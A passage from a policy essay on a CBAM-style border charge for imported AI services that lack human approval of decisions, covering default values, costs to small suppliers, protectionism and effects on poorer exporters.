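Supply chains with many suppliers make the problem worse. Carbon is measured in tonnes, so an importer can add a steel mill's emissions to an aluminium smelter's to get a total for a machine that contains both metals. Autonomy has no similar unit. One supplier may let an agent choose its raw materials, another may let one design a valve, and a third may use AI only to answer emails. Officials could add up what it would have cost to approve all these actions, but they would need to know about each one.

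Trager and colleagues point to emerging standards for tracing digital files through a supply chain and showing that nobody has altered them. These could prove that a valve design came from a particular company's software, but not that an engineer had checked it.

Crediting foreign rules is also harder. *Accounting for Carbon Pricing in Third Countries* (Boute, 2024) examines the complaint that CBAM discriminates by crediting foreign carbon prices but not foreign regulation. An approval charge couldn't credit only prices, because a foreign country's protection would itself be a regulation. Officials would have to judge whether a random check of one claim in ten, for instance, deserved a full deduction, a tenth of one or none.

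### Default values for missing approvals

CBAM uses default values when an importer has no verified emissions data, and an AI charge could do the same. Officials can estimate a country's average steel emissions from its fuel use and production, but they have no comparable data on how many insurance claims the country's companies really review. Until such data exist, the simplest default is to treat every decision as unapproved unless the supplier proves otherwise.

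This spares officials from finding the missing approvals themselves, but it can hurt small suppliers. If a verifier costs €20,000 a year and each review costs 30 cents, a foreign company with 100,000 claims can comply for €50,000 and avoid a €150,000 charge. A company with 10,000 claims would spend €23,000 to avoid a €15,000 charge, so it would pay the charge and leave its claims unreviewed. The break-even point is about 17,000 claims.

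A lower default charge would help small companies but weaken the incentive for large ones. If officials assumed that a country's companies reviewed 40% of claims, the charge would be 90 cents per claim, and a company that reviewed none would save 60 cents. Verified companies could still prove that they had reviewed more.

Default values also work only if verifiers can recognise a real review. If verifiers accept one-second approvals, a strict default only makes fake reviews more profitable. Certification could help by letting officials use a lower default for countries whose regulators run tests with planted errors and publish the results. Officials would then carry out foreign inspections only in the countries they had most reason to doubt.

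### The case for protection and the objections

The main argument for a border measure is that a unilateral rule may not survive without one. If domestic companies keep losing contracts to foreign rivals that skip human approval, they and their workers will press the government to drop the rule. Trager and colleagues warn that competition between countries could produce a "race to the bottom" in AI regulation. A border measure reduces the advantage a country gains from having the weakest rules.

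A border measure may also encourage other governments to adopt similar rules. Resources for the Future's *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* examines CBAM's influence on foreign carbon pricing, which is a partial precedent. The incentive would be weaker for AI approval, because requiring approval wouldn't bring a foreign government the revenue that a carbon tax would. Its companies would avoid the border charge but would have to pay reviewers.

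Critics can reply that companies would shape the measure to benefit themselves. If domestic claims companies persuaded officials that approval took six minutes instead of three, the charge would double to €3.00. A foreign company would then face a cost of €4.00 per claim, against the domestic company's real cost of €2.50. Reviewers' unions and firms that sell oversight software would also have reasons to support the higher figure.

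Officials could limit this by using audited review times and recalculating the charge every year. A market-access condition is safer because it has no rate to inflate. Trager and colleagues note that the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives environmental, social and economic groups equal votes to keep industry from dominating it. An AI standards body could do something similar, although companies would still know more about their own costs than the other board members.

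Another objection is that border charges raise prices. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) calls the HIRE Act "functionally a service-sector tariff" and argues that it would raise information technology costs and delay modernisation. An AI charge would have the same effect on home businesses that buy foreign AI services. If home insurers had been sending a million claims a year to the foreign company at €1.00 each, the charge would cost them up to €1.5 million a year.

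That is 15 cents for each of ten million policies, which many people might accept for a human check on their claim. But if the foreign company pays the charge and reviews nothing, customers pay the 15 cents without getting the check. Customers would pay €3,000 more for the €20,000 software, a serious burden for a small business that competes with foreign firms using unsupervised agents. The argument that oversight is worth its cost has to be made separately for each use of AI.

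A charge could also hurt poorer exporters, which may lack the means to verify approvals. CBAM raises the same problem, and ICAS, a research institute on US-China relations, recommends help building capacity and mutual recognition of carbon costs. For AI, the IAIO could inspect companies on behalf of poor countries, and Christoph suggests using revenue from permits for computing power to fund auditors in countries that lack them. Revenue from an approval charge could also fund these auditors.

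Exporting governments could also collect the money themselves. *A voluntary pollution fee on exports* (Patnaik, Wiley and Schrag, 2026) proposes that American exporters pay a voluntary carbon fee at home instead of paying the EU. A poor country could charge its claims companies €1.50 per unapproved decision if the importing country agreed to deduct that fee from its own charge. This would raise revenue for the poor country's treasury but leave the companies no better off.

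An approval rule could even benefit poorer countries because their wages are lower. The rule creates work for reviewers, and one who costs 30 cents per claim can undercut one who costs €1.50. That advantage disappears if reviewers must be licensed in the importing country. The 2026 Florida bill would have required reviewers to have authority under the state's insurance code. A similar rule for imported services could exclude a competent reviewer in Manila while allowing a Florida adjuster to approve the same claim in seconds.
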